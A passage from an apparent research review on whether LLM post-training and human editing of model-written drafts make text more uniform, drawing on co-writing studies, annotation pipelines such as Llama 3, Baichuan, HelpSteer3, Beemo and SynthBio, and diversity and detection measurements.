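InstructGPT's uniformity may not come from preference training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) followed the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models through successive stages of post-training. At each stage, it sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and measured the average cosine similarity among the answers to each question. After SFT alone, similarity was already above 0.7 for most questions, and the later stages raised it only modestly. This suggests that a developer would gain little diversity by drafting with an SFT model instead of a preference-trained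 one.

Fortier and colleagues also found that base models can be just as repetitive with certain prompts. They asked base models to complete a sentence that began "Here is a metaphor about time". Llama 3.1 8B's completions compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, so that it read like an assistant's reply, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. Two other base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. The test covered only five metaphor topics and three fairly small models, but it shows a weakness in the argument for using base-model drafts.

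In the essay experiment, GPT-3 continued essays that people had partly written, the kind of task where base models are most varied. To draft a demonstration, a base model has to write a complete answer as an assistant would. A prompt that reliably gets it to do this may remove much of the variety that made it attractive. GPT-3's good results in the experiment are therefore weak evidence of how well a base model would draft for annotators.

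Quality creates a further difficulty. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety among unusable outputs has little value. For creative writing, they multiply the quality scores of two texts, each between 0 and 1, by one minus their similarity:

effective diversity = V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity)

Suppose two base-model stories each have a quality of 0.3 and their similarity is 0.1, while two tuned-model stories each have a quality of 0.8 and their similarity is 0.6. The tuned pair scores higher (0.256 against 0.081), although its stories are much more alike. The measured results for creative writing reversed in the same way. Tuned models were far less diverse than base models before the adjustment for quality (an effect of −3.60 standard deviations) and more diverse after it (+1.50).

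The adjustment is probably too harsh for drafts that a person will correct. An editor can repair a clumsy but original story, so some of the variety that Shypula and colleagues discount would survive into the finished demonstration. Repairs take time, though, and if a draft is bad enough the annotator may as well start again, losing the speed that made editing attractive. The writers in the essay experiment avoided this problem because they could pick the best of five short suggestions or ignore them all. The tuned models' advantage also came largely from producing more usable text. When Shypula and colleagues compared only programs that ran correctly, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models trained with SFT alone. Because editing makes all drafts usable, that comparison may be more relevant to annotation.

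Nobody can now repeat the essay experiment with the original models, because OpenAI scheduled both for withdrawal on January 4, 2024, in its notice *GPT-4 API general availability*. Developers who want a base model today have to use a newer one, whose training data may already contain a good deal of assistant-written text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement for the original GPT-3 model, matched human writing well on one dimension of style where most other models failed. The paper suggests this was likely because the model had no instruction tuning and predated training on text from earlier language models. A newer base model, Llama 3.1, matched human writing best overall, so recent training data hasn't removed the base models' advantage in style. But in the metaphor tests, the more recent Qwen3 base model needed less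 prompting to converge than the other two. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be because it had seen more assistant-style examples during pre-training.

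## Co-writing studies since then, pooled and compared

Padmakumar and He tested one way of writing with a model on one kind of essay. Other researchers have since given people story ideas, ten-word completions and whole drafts. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effects from 19 such studies and found that AI use made people's work slightly more alike on average. The size of the effect depends on the task, how much of the model's text people keep and what they are trying to achieve.

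### The pooled effect

The meta-analysis included only studies that compared people who used generative AI with people who worked alone. The search covered work published between 2022 and early 2026, according to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). Many of the studies measured similarity with embeddings, while others used experts' ratings of how varied the meanings were.

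*Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous*, by the same two researchers, reports an average effect of d = 0.334. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means about 63% of AI-assisted pieces are more similar to their peers than the average unaided piece is to its own. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

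The 61 effects are not all independent, because a study that scores the same essays in three ways contributes three of them. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error in each measurement from real differences within and between studies. The effect held in their sensitivity analyses, and they could not explain it by publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none.

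The effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas within set limits, such as ways to improve public transport, and weaker in very open exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. Dolan reports no strong evidence of differences among the other three kinds of task (open exercises, writing and visual art). Many prompts in a demonstration dataset resemble the public transport question, since they ask for a plan, advice or a solution under stated conditions. The average may understate the effect for those prompts.

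A pooled d also combines values calculated in different ways. Some researchers compute d from pairs of texts, and others from each writer's average similarity to everyone else. Averages vary less than single pairs, so dividing the same rise in similarity by the spread of the averages gives a larger d. The figure of 0.33 is good evidence that similarity rises, but it doesn't reliably show by how much in any particular workflow.

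### From single ideas to whole drafts

A model can make stories more alike even when people do the writing. In *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2023) ran an online experiment in which a model supplied only story ideas. They randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group worked with no mention of AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and the third could ask for five. Access to the ideas made individual stories more creative but the collection less diverse. Anderson and colleagues (2024) also found less diversity across users in a study of brainstorming.

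Suggestions can also make one group write more like another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly assigned them to write with or without GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four pieces in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. When a writer paused, the model suggested up to ten words, which the writer could accept with the tab key. The model's words made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

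AI made essays more alike within each country (d = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the United States). The mixing calculation would predict a larger rise in India, where writers used more of the model's text, but the two rises were statistically indistinguishable. Average similarity between the two countries' essays increased more, from 0.48 to 0.54 (d = 0.44). To see which group had moved more, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers in one country with unassisted writers in the other. AI moved Indian essays toward unassisted American ones (d = 0.22) more than it moved American essays toward unassisted Indian ones (d = 0.12).

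These comparisons have the same statistical weakness as the t-tests in the GPT-3 experiment, because the 1,104 pairs of essays written without AI by Indians come from only 24 people. The gap between 0.22 and 0.12 is therefore only suggestive.

A classifier that Agarwal and colleagues trained to tell Indian essays from American ones also supports the finding that the two countries' styles converged. Its accuracy was 90.6% on unassisted essays and 83.5% on assisted ones. On the leave emails, which gave writers no reason to name a dish or a festival, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. That is barely better than always guessing "Indian", which would be right 55% of the time because 36 of the 65 people who wrote with AI were Indian.

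The content changed as well. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival was always Christmas. No Indian writer chose sushi without AI, but three of the assisted essays were about it. One unassisted essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an assisted one opened with lights and sweets and ended with happiness and warmth. The share of different words in Indian essays rose to the American level, so wording and content moved in opposite directions, as in the admissions essays. A developer who hires annotators in several countries for variety could lose some of it by giving them all the same model's drafts.

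Jo and Raghavan come closest to testing people who edit complete drafts. They ran one trial in which 200 people wrote a short story and another in which 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half the people in each trial had to use GPT-5 mini at least once but could use it however they liked. Of those people, 91% asked for at least one full draft in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial.

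The model's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final submissions on embedding measures, and 36% more similar on lexical measures. Even after people edited them, assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 embedding tests. In the story trial, the lexical difference had almost disappeared by submission, but most of the embedding differences remained. Revision apparently restored variety in wording more fully than variety in plot and narrative style. This evidence is statistically more reliable than a test on pairs because Jo and Raghavan estimated uncertainty by recalculating the average with one participant left out at a time.

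Incentives changed how much of the model's text people kept. In the pitch trial, the median share kept was 87% when the bonus rewarded quality and 67% when it rewarded originality. The originality group's pitches were significantly more diverse on six of seven embedding measures. The story trial found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. People who kept little of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. However, they chose how much to keep, so they may have been more independent writers from the start. People with more experience of AI kept more of its text, so annotation teams that work with a model every day may also keep more.

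Annotators would probably recover less diversity than these participants did, because they work to a quality standard and don't get the five minutes of planning the story writers had before they could use the model.

Drawing drafts from several models might not help much either. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's. When the researchers changed the settings to make the output more random, it became nonsense.

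### Does AI change style or meaning?

Two studies of AI rewriting seem to conflict. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed over 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and concluded that AI makes style more uniform but largely preserves meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that AI changes the meaning too.

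Most of the 880,000 texts were Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onwards. Sourati and colleagues averaged five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure into a complexity score for each text, and tracked how much this score varied between texts each month. After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in all three sources. It had already been falling among the abstracts, but the decline became steeper. The share of texts that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later falls in variance on Reddit and among the abstracts, but not in the news articles.

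Such trends cannot prove that AI was the cause, so Sourati and colleagues also had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variance usually fell, and the significant reductions they highlight range from 21% to 50%. The results depended on the model and the instruction. Llama 3 halved the variance when it rephrased Reddit stories, but increased it by 23% when it corrected the syntax and grammar of abstracts.

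To check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, the researchers compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite, using texts from all seven datasets. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four members of the team also read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated their similarity of content at 2.97 out of 3 on average.

Two stories can have the same complexity score and nothing else in common. A fall in the score's variance therefore shows that the range of styles has narrowed, but not whether the range of plots or opinions has. Sourati and colleagues checked whether each text kept its meaning, but not whether the collection kept its range of meanings.

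Abdulhai and colleagues looked more directly at opinions by asking 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 of them had access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 28 had the model write little or none of their text, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and their essays formed a tight cluster away from the human ones. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. Some of this difference may reflect who chose to use the model heavily, since people with weak opinions on the question might have been more willing to let a model answer it.

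Heavy users of AI described their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without it did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. An annotator could likewise notice that an edited answer sounds like the model and still consider it good work.

A second comparison avoids the problem of self-selection. In 2021, a group of 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues later gave three models the same first versions and feedback, with instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay. They plotted how far and in which direction each revision moved the essay's embedding. The students' revisions moved the embeddings short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them farther, in a common direction, and into a region of the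 plot that contained no human essay.

This happened even when the model was asked to make minimal edits. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It dropped the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

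The two studies mostly measure different things. A high similarity between each text and its own rewrite is compatible with a marked convergence of the whole collection, provided that the small changes all go the same way. Suppose that two original texts have a cosine similarity of s, and that each rewrite has a similarity of r to its original. If all the change is in one shared direction that has nothing to do with the originals, the similarity between the two rewrites is

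s′ = r² × s + (1 − r²)

If s is 0.48, the average similarity between unassisted Indian and American essays, and r is 0.95, similarity rises to 0.53, almost as large an increase as Agarwal and colleagues measured. If each text instead changes in its own unrelated direction, the second term disappears and similarity falls to 0.43. These numbers are only illustrative because the studies use different embedding models.

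The same reasoning applies to editing drafts. Suppose a model's drafts have an average similarity of 0.90, and annotators change each one by the same modest amount in unrelated directions. The edited versions would still have an average similarity of 0.81. Small, varied edits add diversity, but most of the similarity remains if the drafts start very close together.

Studies still disagree about light editing. Sourati and colleagues found that meaning survived when models corrected syntax and grammar, while Abdulhai and colleagues give examples in which a grammar edit altered an argument. The kind of text may explain some of the disagreement. Changing a few words can reverse an opinion essay's position and leave its embedding very similar, but a short story has no thesis to reverse. Scoring the positions in both studies' texts before and after rewriting would help resolve this.

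Abdulhai and colleagues also found a shift in professional writing. A detector classified 21% of the reviews for a major machine learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. The researchers compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one human review and one AI-generated review. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were about a point higher on average, and those reviews put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Comparing reviews of the same papers rules out paper quality as the cause, but reviewers who had a model write their reviews may have been more lenient anyway.

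### Reacting to suggestions

Padmakumar and He concluded that working with a model did not affect people's own words or arguments. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, give reasons to doubt the conclusion about arguments. They asked 19 people to write about the effect of social media on society with a GPT-3-based assistant that was instructed to favour one side, either for or against social media. Straight afterwards, the researchers replayed each session to the writer and asked what they had been thinking at each point.

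Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often while the writer was still working out what to say. The writers stopped thinking about their next point, read the suggestion and considered whether they agreed with it. Their standard for accepting it was low. Several accepted text because it did not contradict what they had planned to write, or because it was better phrased than they thought they could manage. They then personalized it by changing words, adding examples or describing their own experience. One participant summed up the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Bhat and colleagues call this process reactive writing.

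Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote arguments against its points, so it still set their topic. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". The writers still felt in control because they could refuse or change any sentence, and few seem to have noticed that they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

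To look for the same pattern on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per session. In sessions without AI, pauses long enough to trigger a suggestion added up to only 72 seconds. The difference suggests that people spent about 40 seconds of each session evaluating suggestions.

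Essays tended to cover the topics that the assistant suggested. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Suggestions on a topic still predicted whether the essay covered it after the researchers accounted for the text that people had accepted directly.

This is compatible with Padmakumar and He's finding on wording, since people can put a suggested idea into their own words. But their finding on ideas is probably too optimistic.

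An ordinary assistant may steer people less than the one in these logs, which was instructed to take sides. Its suggestions kept returning to a few topics, which would narrow the essays in each group more than balanced suggestions would. Still, any assistant has to suggest something, and Bhat and colleagues argue that how people read and judge suggestions does not depend on how obvious the bias is.

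An annotator who corrects a complete draft is likely to react to it even more than these writers reacted to suggestions, because the annotator may read the draft before thinking about the prompt. The writers also used personal experience to make suggestions their own, and personal experience usually doesn't belong in an assistant's answer.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs, from a small group of studies, that after people use AI, their ideas stay more alike even on later tasks they do without it. If the same is true of annotators who have spent months correcting one model's drafts, the demonstrations they later write from scratch would be less varied than those of people who never saw the drafts.

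## What published pipelines do with edited drafts, and how much editors change

Unlike most people in the co-writing experiments, an annotator corrects an answer for a developer. The developer may use the edited answer as a demonstration, or only to teach another model what a better answer looks like. That choice and the amount of text the annotator changes both affect how much of the draft's uniformity can reach the finished assistant.

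### Where the edited text goes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's annotators compared two answers from different models, marked which one they preferred and by how much, and could then improve the preferred answer. They either rewrote it directly or gave the model feedback and had it refine its own text, so some "edited" answers may contain no human-written words. For part of the data, this produced three ranked versions (edited, chosen and rejected), which Meta used to train its reward model.

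Edited answers do not appear among the paper's main sources of SFT data. For the annotators' prompts, Meta used rejection sampling: the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model picked the best. The editors' work therefore influenced these demonstrations mainly through the reward model's scores, and a reward model can only pick from answers the language model has already written. The invented model that wrote free verse 5% of the time would produce at least one free-verse poem in 40% of batches of ten and 79% of batches of thirty, and the reward model would still have to score that poem highest. Some edited text may also have reached the model through DPO, which used recent batches of the same preference data.

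*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* describes a pipeline in which the answers that annotators modified went into both the SFT data and the preference data.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained models on 14,461 answers that people had revised in response to written feedback. One Llama 3.3 model learned to revise drafts, and another learned to write the feedback. The researchers then ran this automatic system on more than 22,000 prompts and trained assistants on its output. One assistant's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, rose from 62.4 to 88.8. The human editors had worked on drafts from more than a dozen models, but a single model wrote all the drafts in the automatic stage, so the final training set lost a source of variety that the human dataset had.

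Whether an edited answer is used for SFT or preference training affects how much the model learns from the draft. Suppose an editor replaces 60 words of a 200-word draft. In SFT, the model learns to imitate all 200 words, including the 140 kept from the draft. If preference training compares the edited answer with its draft, the 140 shared words largely cancel out, and most of the signal comes from the 60 that changed. Using edits as preferences should therefore pass on fewer of the drafting model's habits than using them as demonstrations. None of the three projects reports testing this, and preference training can reduce a model's diversity in other ways.

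### Which drafts reach an editor

| | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts per prompt | Two, from two models | Five, from three models | Two, from a pool of more than a dozen models |
| Drafts that people edit | The preferred answer, for some prompts | The best answer, if it falls short | Answers that are neither perfect nor useless |
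| Model help for annotators | They may have the model refine its answer | Critiques from a model | Prohibited |
| Main use of edited text | Reward model | SFT and preference data | Training an editing model |
| Share of text changed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported (length only) |
| Similarity among edited answers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The last two rows show the most important gap in these accounts. All three projects considered the variety of prompts or drafts, but none measured whether the edited answers were more alike than answers people would have written unaided.

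The choice of drafts also affects what editing can add. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most reviewers rated perfectly helpful, because editors could not meaningfully improve them, and answers that most rated unhelpful, because those needed complete rewriting. This uses editors' time efficiently, but it excludes the cases where an editor would have had to start again, which seem the most likely to produce text unlike the drafts.

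Meta drew its drafts from models with different training recipes, partly to make the data more diverse. Baichuan sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and filtered out answers whose wording overlapped too much. Such steps give annotators more varied drafts to choose from, but a demonstration dataset with one answer per prompt keeps only one of them. Wang and colleagues generated drafts at temperature zero, where a model always takes its most probable next token, so the drafts for any one prompt varied only because they came from different models.

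Meta also had to reduce overused patterns in its data, which was mostly written by models. In early rounds the team found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and it limited the share of examples with phrases such as "I apologize". It also dropped dialogues that were too close in meaning to ones already kept. Filters like these reduce repetition across prompts, but they cannot add answers that no model wrote. In later rounds Meta instructed the model to follow a desired tone, style or format when writing candidate answers, so some of the uniformity was deliberate.

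Baichuan's developers also worried that inconsistent style could keep a model from learning a coherent way to respond. They added a description of the desired style to the prompt, which preserved some variety because the model could learn to answer some requests concisely and others in detail. They also thought it unrealistic to expect annotators always to write good answers to creative or specialised prompts, so for these they collected well-written public texts and generated prompts to match. The public texts add variety from outside the drafting models to creative writing, where a narrow set of answers would probably be most noticeable.

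### Editors' incentives

Wang and colleagues recruited more than 7,000 annotators and prohibited them from using language models, which keeps a second model's writing patterns out of the edits. For each prompt, three to five people wrote feedback on the drafts, and people from a separate group then edited the drafts.

Early in the project, many editors ignored the reviewers' feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In samples of these disagreements, the researchers found that the reviewers were right much more often than the editors. Their explanation is that editors have a reason not to notice a flaw that would take a lot of work to repair, while reviewers lose nothing by pointing it out. In 3,274 cases, the researchers had both an edit that ignored the feedback and one that followed it. Edits that ignored the feedback shortened the answer by 122 characters on average,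 while those that followed it lengthened the answer by about 33, which fits the explanation because deleting text is easier than writing it. An annotator who has to both judge and repair a draft has the same incentive to leave the difficult parts alone.

Separating the two jobs should lead to more substantial repairs, but it leaves less room for individual judgement. Wang and colleagues kept only the three reviews of each answer that agreed most about its helpfulness, because outliers tended to be mistaken. They also classed edits that followed the editor's own opinion as bad. Both decisions probably made the data more accurate, but they brought thousands of people closer to a shared standard. This reduces the differences between editors, which are one of the few things that could make edited drafts less alike.

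### How much wording survives

Nvidia's edited answers were 170 characters longer than their drafts on average, or about 10%. Most of the growth came from programming answers, which gained an average of 782 characters, probably because editors added comments, explanations and unusual cases. In the other categories the average change was less than 100 characters. But an editor can replace every sentence without changing an answer's length, so these figures are weak evidence of how much wording survived.

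A training failure is a better clue that editors keep most of a draft. The first version of the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to copy because human edits preserve "most initial tokens", so copying easily gets most of the output right. Further training against a reward model that penalised copying solved the problem.

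*Beemo* reports that its 25 expert annotators changed 70% of a draft on average, although its guidelines recommended 20% to 40%. Some annotators said the recommended range was hard to follow and that rewriting a whole section could work better than correcting parts of it. The average excludes drafts they accepted as perfect, which would have scored zero, and drafts they rejected as beyond repair.

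If editors typically change 70% of a draft, the earlier estimate that a model supplies three-fifths to four-fifths of an edited answer is far too high. With a model share of 30%, the mixing calculation gives an average similarity of 0.17, barely above the 0.15 for purely human text. However, the calculation assumes that an editor's new words are independent of the draft. *Beemo* gives reason to doubt this, noting that the core content of the answers stayed the same even at high edit ratios.

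Each prompt in the benchmark also has an answer that a person wrote without seeing the draft. The average BERTScore similarity was 0.83 between a draft and its edited version, and 0.72 between a draft and the independent answer. Drafts averaged 216 tokens, edited answers 184, and independent answers 153, so editing closed only about half of the length gap. On open-ended writing tasks, such as poems, it closed about a third.

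The benchmark is mainly for testing software that detects AI-generated text, but the test results also offer evidence of what survives editing. The scores below are the probability that a detector ranks a random pair of texts in the right order, so 50% is chance. One detector, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two language models. The other uses the average log probability that one model, Qwen2-7B, assigns to each token.

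| Texts to tell apart | Binoculars | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and independent human answer | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Expert-edited draft and independent human answer | 61.2% | 78.0% |
| Draft and expert-edited draft | 76.8% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o-edited draft and independent human answer | 78.2% | 81.3% |
| Llama-edited draft and independent human answer | 79.9% | 84.5% |

*Beemo* concludes that expert editing evades detection. The Binoculars results fit this conclusion well, but the log-probability detector still distinguished expert-edited answers from independently written ones fairly reliably. By that measure, the edited text was closer to the drafts than to human writing, with more predictable wording.

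The share of changed text reveals little by itself. GPT-4o changed about 60% of a draft and Llama 3.1 about 80%, with the human experts in between, but both detectors distinguished the models' edits from independent human answers more easily than they did the experts' edits. Most detectors also separated drafts from edited versions about equally well whether experts had changed 20% to 40% of the text or 60% to 80%.

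Detection is only indirect evidence about diversity, because texts can be recognisably machine-written and still cover many ideas. *Beemo* does not compare the edited answers with one another. It has only one edited answer per prompt, so it also can't show whether two people editing different drafts would end up with similar answers.

### Habits that professional writers remove

The most detailed record of editors' changes comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 people with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The paragraphs averaged 205 words. The models were given instructions based on published human writing and asked to be original and avoid clichés and ornamental language.

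Before the main study, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories:

- clichés
- unnecessary exposition, which states what a reader could infer
- purple prose, or needlessly ornate writing
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward word choice
- inconsistent tense

In the main study the writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Awkward word choice accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%.

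The three drafting models needed much the same corrections. GPT-4o used slightly more purple prose and Llama 3.1 more unnecessary exposition, but the writers saw no significant difference in quality. All three models shared peculiar stock phrases, and the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the drafts. Using several drafting models may therefore add less variety of style than a developer expects. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect the models were similar because their training data overlapped, or because one model was trained on another's output.

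Even these editors left many of the models' recurring patterns in place. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for sequences of word types that were common in the drafts but not in the published paragraphs. One such pattern produces phrases like "a pang of nostalgia and", which may look acceptable in a single paragraph. For the patterns listed in the paper, the writers edited between 27% and 54% of occurrences and left the rest.

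Most changes were also local. Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. Of the edits that were not deletions, 70% kept the original meaning, defined as a BERTScore above 0.6. That leaves fewer than two meaning-changing replacements or insertions per paragraph. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary because the scores form a continuum.

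Some edits added new ideas. In one draft, a character's pause was a reprieve from "unsaid words". The editor changed the pause to time for the character to think of what to say, and added that she had not told the others that her boyfriend was Black. This added detail gives the scene a specific conflict that the draft only hinted at.

Editors also changed the same draft in different ways. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, averaging 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. In one paragraph, all three objected to a phrase comparing some numbers to an unsolvable riddle. One writer had the numbers simply stare back, another had them barrel over one another, and the third deleted the phrase. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that such differences prevent homogenization. They should reduce it, but the study doesn't test whether the edited paragraphs are more alike than paragraphs the same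 writers wrote from scratch, so it doesn't show how much variety the edits restored.

Better drafts also received fewer changes. Paragraphs that writers rated 2 out of 10 averaged 10.2 edits, while those rated 10 averaged 2.4. If the drafts of better models still resemble one another, an edited dataset could become more uniform as its quality rises.

### Structure and choice of points

Editors clearly fix factual errors, clumsy phrasing, clichés and the chatty openings typical of AI assistants. They seem to leave a draft's structure and choice of points alone, but this is less certain. It has to be inferred from other evidence, because none of these projects recorded how often an editor reordered an argument, chose a different form or replaced the main idea.

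An example from *Beemo* shows how an edit can replace nearly all the words but keep the form. Given a prompt for a short poem about a sheep adventuring on a hill, Llama 2 wrote two rhyming couplets. The editor rewrote almost every line, making the imagery richer and the rhythm better. The edited poem also has two rhyming couplets, and its third line still begins with the sheep's soft wool. Measured by the words changed, this is a nearly complete rewrite, but someone starting from the prompt alone might have written a limerick or a haiku.

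Other edits in the benchmark changed more of the draft. For a love note meant to fit on a sticky note, an editor replaced a string of compliments with a play on the letters of the word "focus". Editors sometimes abandon a draft's approach, particularly when it plainly fails the request. They have less reason to abandon an obvious approach when the draft is competent, because there is nothing to correct.

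The professional writers made few large structural changes, but this may reflect the task as much as their preferences. In the editing software, they highlighted a span of text, rewrote it and assigned one of the seven categories, none of which covers the organisation of a whole paragraph or the choice of subject. Nvidia's finding about incentives suggests that editors would often avoid such changes even if the software made them easy, at least when nobody has asked for them.

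### Training a judge on edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) later used the same corpus of writers' corrections, by then 1,282 pairs of drafts and edited versions, to train reward models for writing quality. They tested these on 4,729 comparisons between texts, most of them judged by experts. The best reward model agreed with the human judgements 74% of the time. GPT-4o, given no examples, agreed 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

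GPT-4o's errors matter for pipelines that use language models to filter training data. It matched expert preferences in only 38% of comparisons involving the edited paragraphs, and in 7.5% of comparisons between AI-generated text and human writing in another part of the test. Baichuan and Meta both used language models to score candidate answers. A judge with this bias could undo part of the editors' work by scoring the original drafts above the corrected versions. The test covers only writing quality, and its models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges may do better.

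When the researchers applied the experts' corrections to a paragraph one at a time, the specialised reward model's median score rose by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale with each correction. They then used the model to choose among 20 automatically edited versions of a draft. Professional writers gave the chosen versions an average rank of 1.58 out of three, compared with 2.09 for a randomly selected edited version and 2.26 for the unedited draft.

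This lets developers use human edits without training directly on the draft text that survives in them, but its effect on diversity is unknown. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured quality, not how much the chosen versions resembled one another. A reward model that penalises clichés should remove some of the phrases that drafts share, but it could also steer every text towards the taste of the small group of writers who supplied the edits.

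Their last experiment suggests that much of the weakness in AI drafts is in their content. They retrained the reward model with some published human writing and used it to score new paragraphs. With prompts of about 30 words, language models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, while award-winning authors scored 8.9. When the prompt gave 150 to 200 words of detail about what to write, the newest models reached about 7.0. The models improved when someone else supplied the ideas, so better phrasing alone would probably not have closed the gap. The comparison favours the human authors somewhat, because the reward model's training data included paragraphs by five of them, all with the maximum score.

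## SynthBio and WANLI: datasets made by revising machine text

Supplying a model with content can make its drafts better and more varied. Yuan and colleagues used this approach to produce fictional biographies for SynthBio, and Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used it to produce short reasoning problems for *WANLI*. Both teams controlled what the model wrote about and had people review the drafts. The resulting datasets were in some respects more varied than the human-written ones they aimed to improve on, but both still showed some of the drafting model's tendencies.

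### Fictional lives with attributes fixed in advance

SynthBio tests systems that turn lists of facts into prose. The existing dataset for this task, WikiBio, pairs 728,321 Wikipedia infoboxes (panels of basic facts about a person) with the opening paragraphs of their articles. Its biographies often contain facts that their infoboxes lack, and about five times as many biographies use "he" as use "she".

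The work on SynthBio alternated between software and people:

1. A program chose each person's occupation, nationality, birth date and gender.
2. A language model invented a name and then other facts, such as parents, education and cause of death.
3. Raters checked that each infobox was plausible (no saxophonists before the saxophone existed) and edited 44% of them.
4. A closely related model wrote three biographies from each corrected infobox.
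5. Raters corrected each biography to match its infobox, or discarded it if they couldn't fix it within two minutes.

The raters discarded 43% of the 8,304 drafted biographies and edited 4,555 of the 4,692 they kept. The average edit distance was 560 characters, although some of the most useful edits changed only a pronoun.

The program contributed most to the variety of SynthBio's content. It assigned 350 people to each of eight occupations, so mountaineers were as common as musicians. In WikiBio, musicians make up 11.7% of the entries and mountaineers 0.009%. The program also drew nationalities from five random countries per occupation and made a third of the people non-binary.

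Only 9% of the drafts mainly used "they", which partly undid this plan. The figure rose to 23% in the final set. Raters could restore this variety because the infobox gave the person's gender, so a wrong pronoun counted as an error. Discarding some drafts may also have contributed to the rise.

SynthBio spreads its entries evenly, but over a narrow range of subjects. Its eight infobox types cover only about 31% of WikiBio, and Yuan and colleagues left out politicians and soldiers because the infoboxes for those groups were too complicated.

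The model's tendencies remained in attributes that nobody had fixed in advance. Western institutions and awards are too common, and one Korean man serves in the US military. About 5.1% of the people have a PhD, compared with 2% of the US population. The four fictional writers printed in the paper as samples come from Turkey, Andorra, Costa Rica and Germany, yet all four have PhDs and three died of heart attacks. Four people are a tiny sample. Each life is believable by itself, which helps explain why reviewers left such patterns in.

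### How much did review widen the wording?

Yuan and colleagues measured the share of unique word pairs before and after review. They also measured perplexity, which is low when another model (here GPT-2) predicts the text well. The word totals below are the number of biographies multiplied by their average length.

| | Biographies | Total words | Unique word pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
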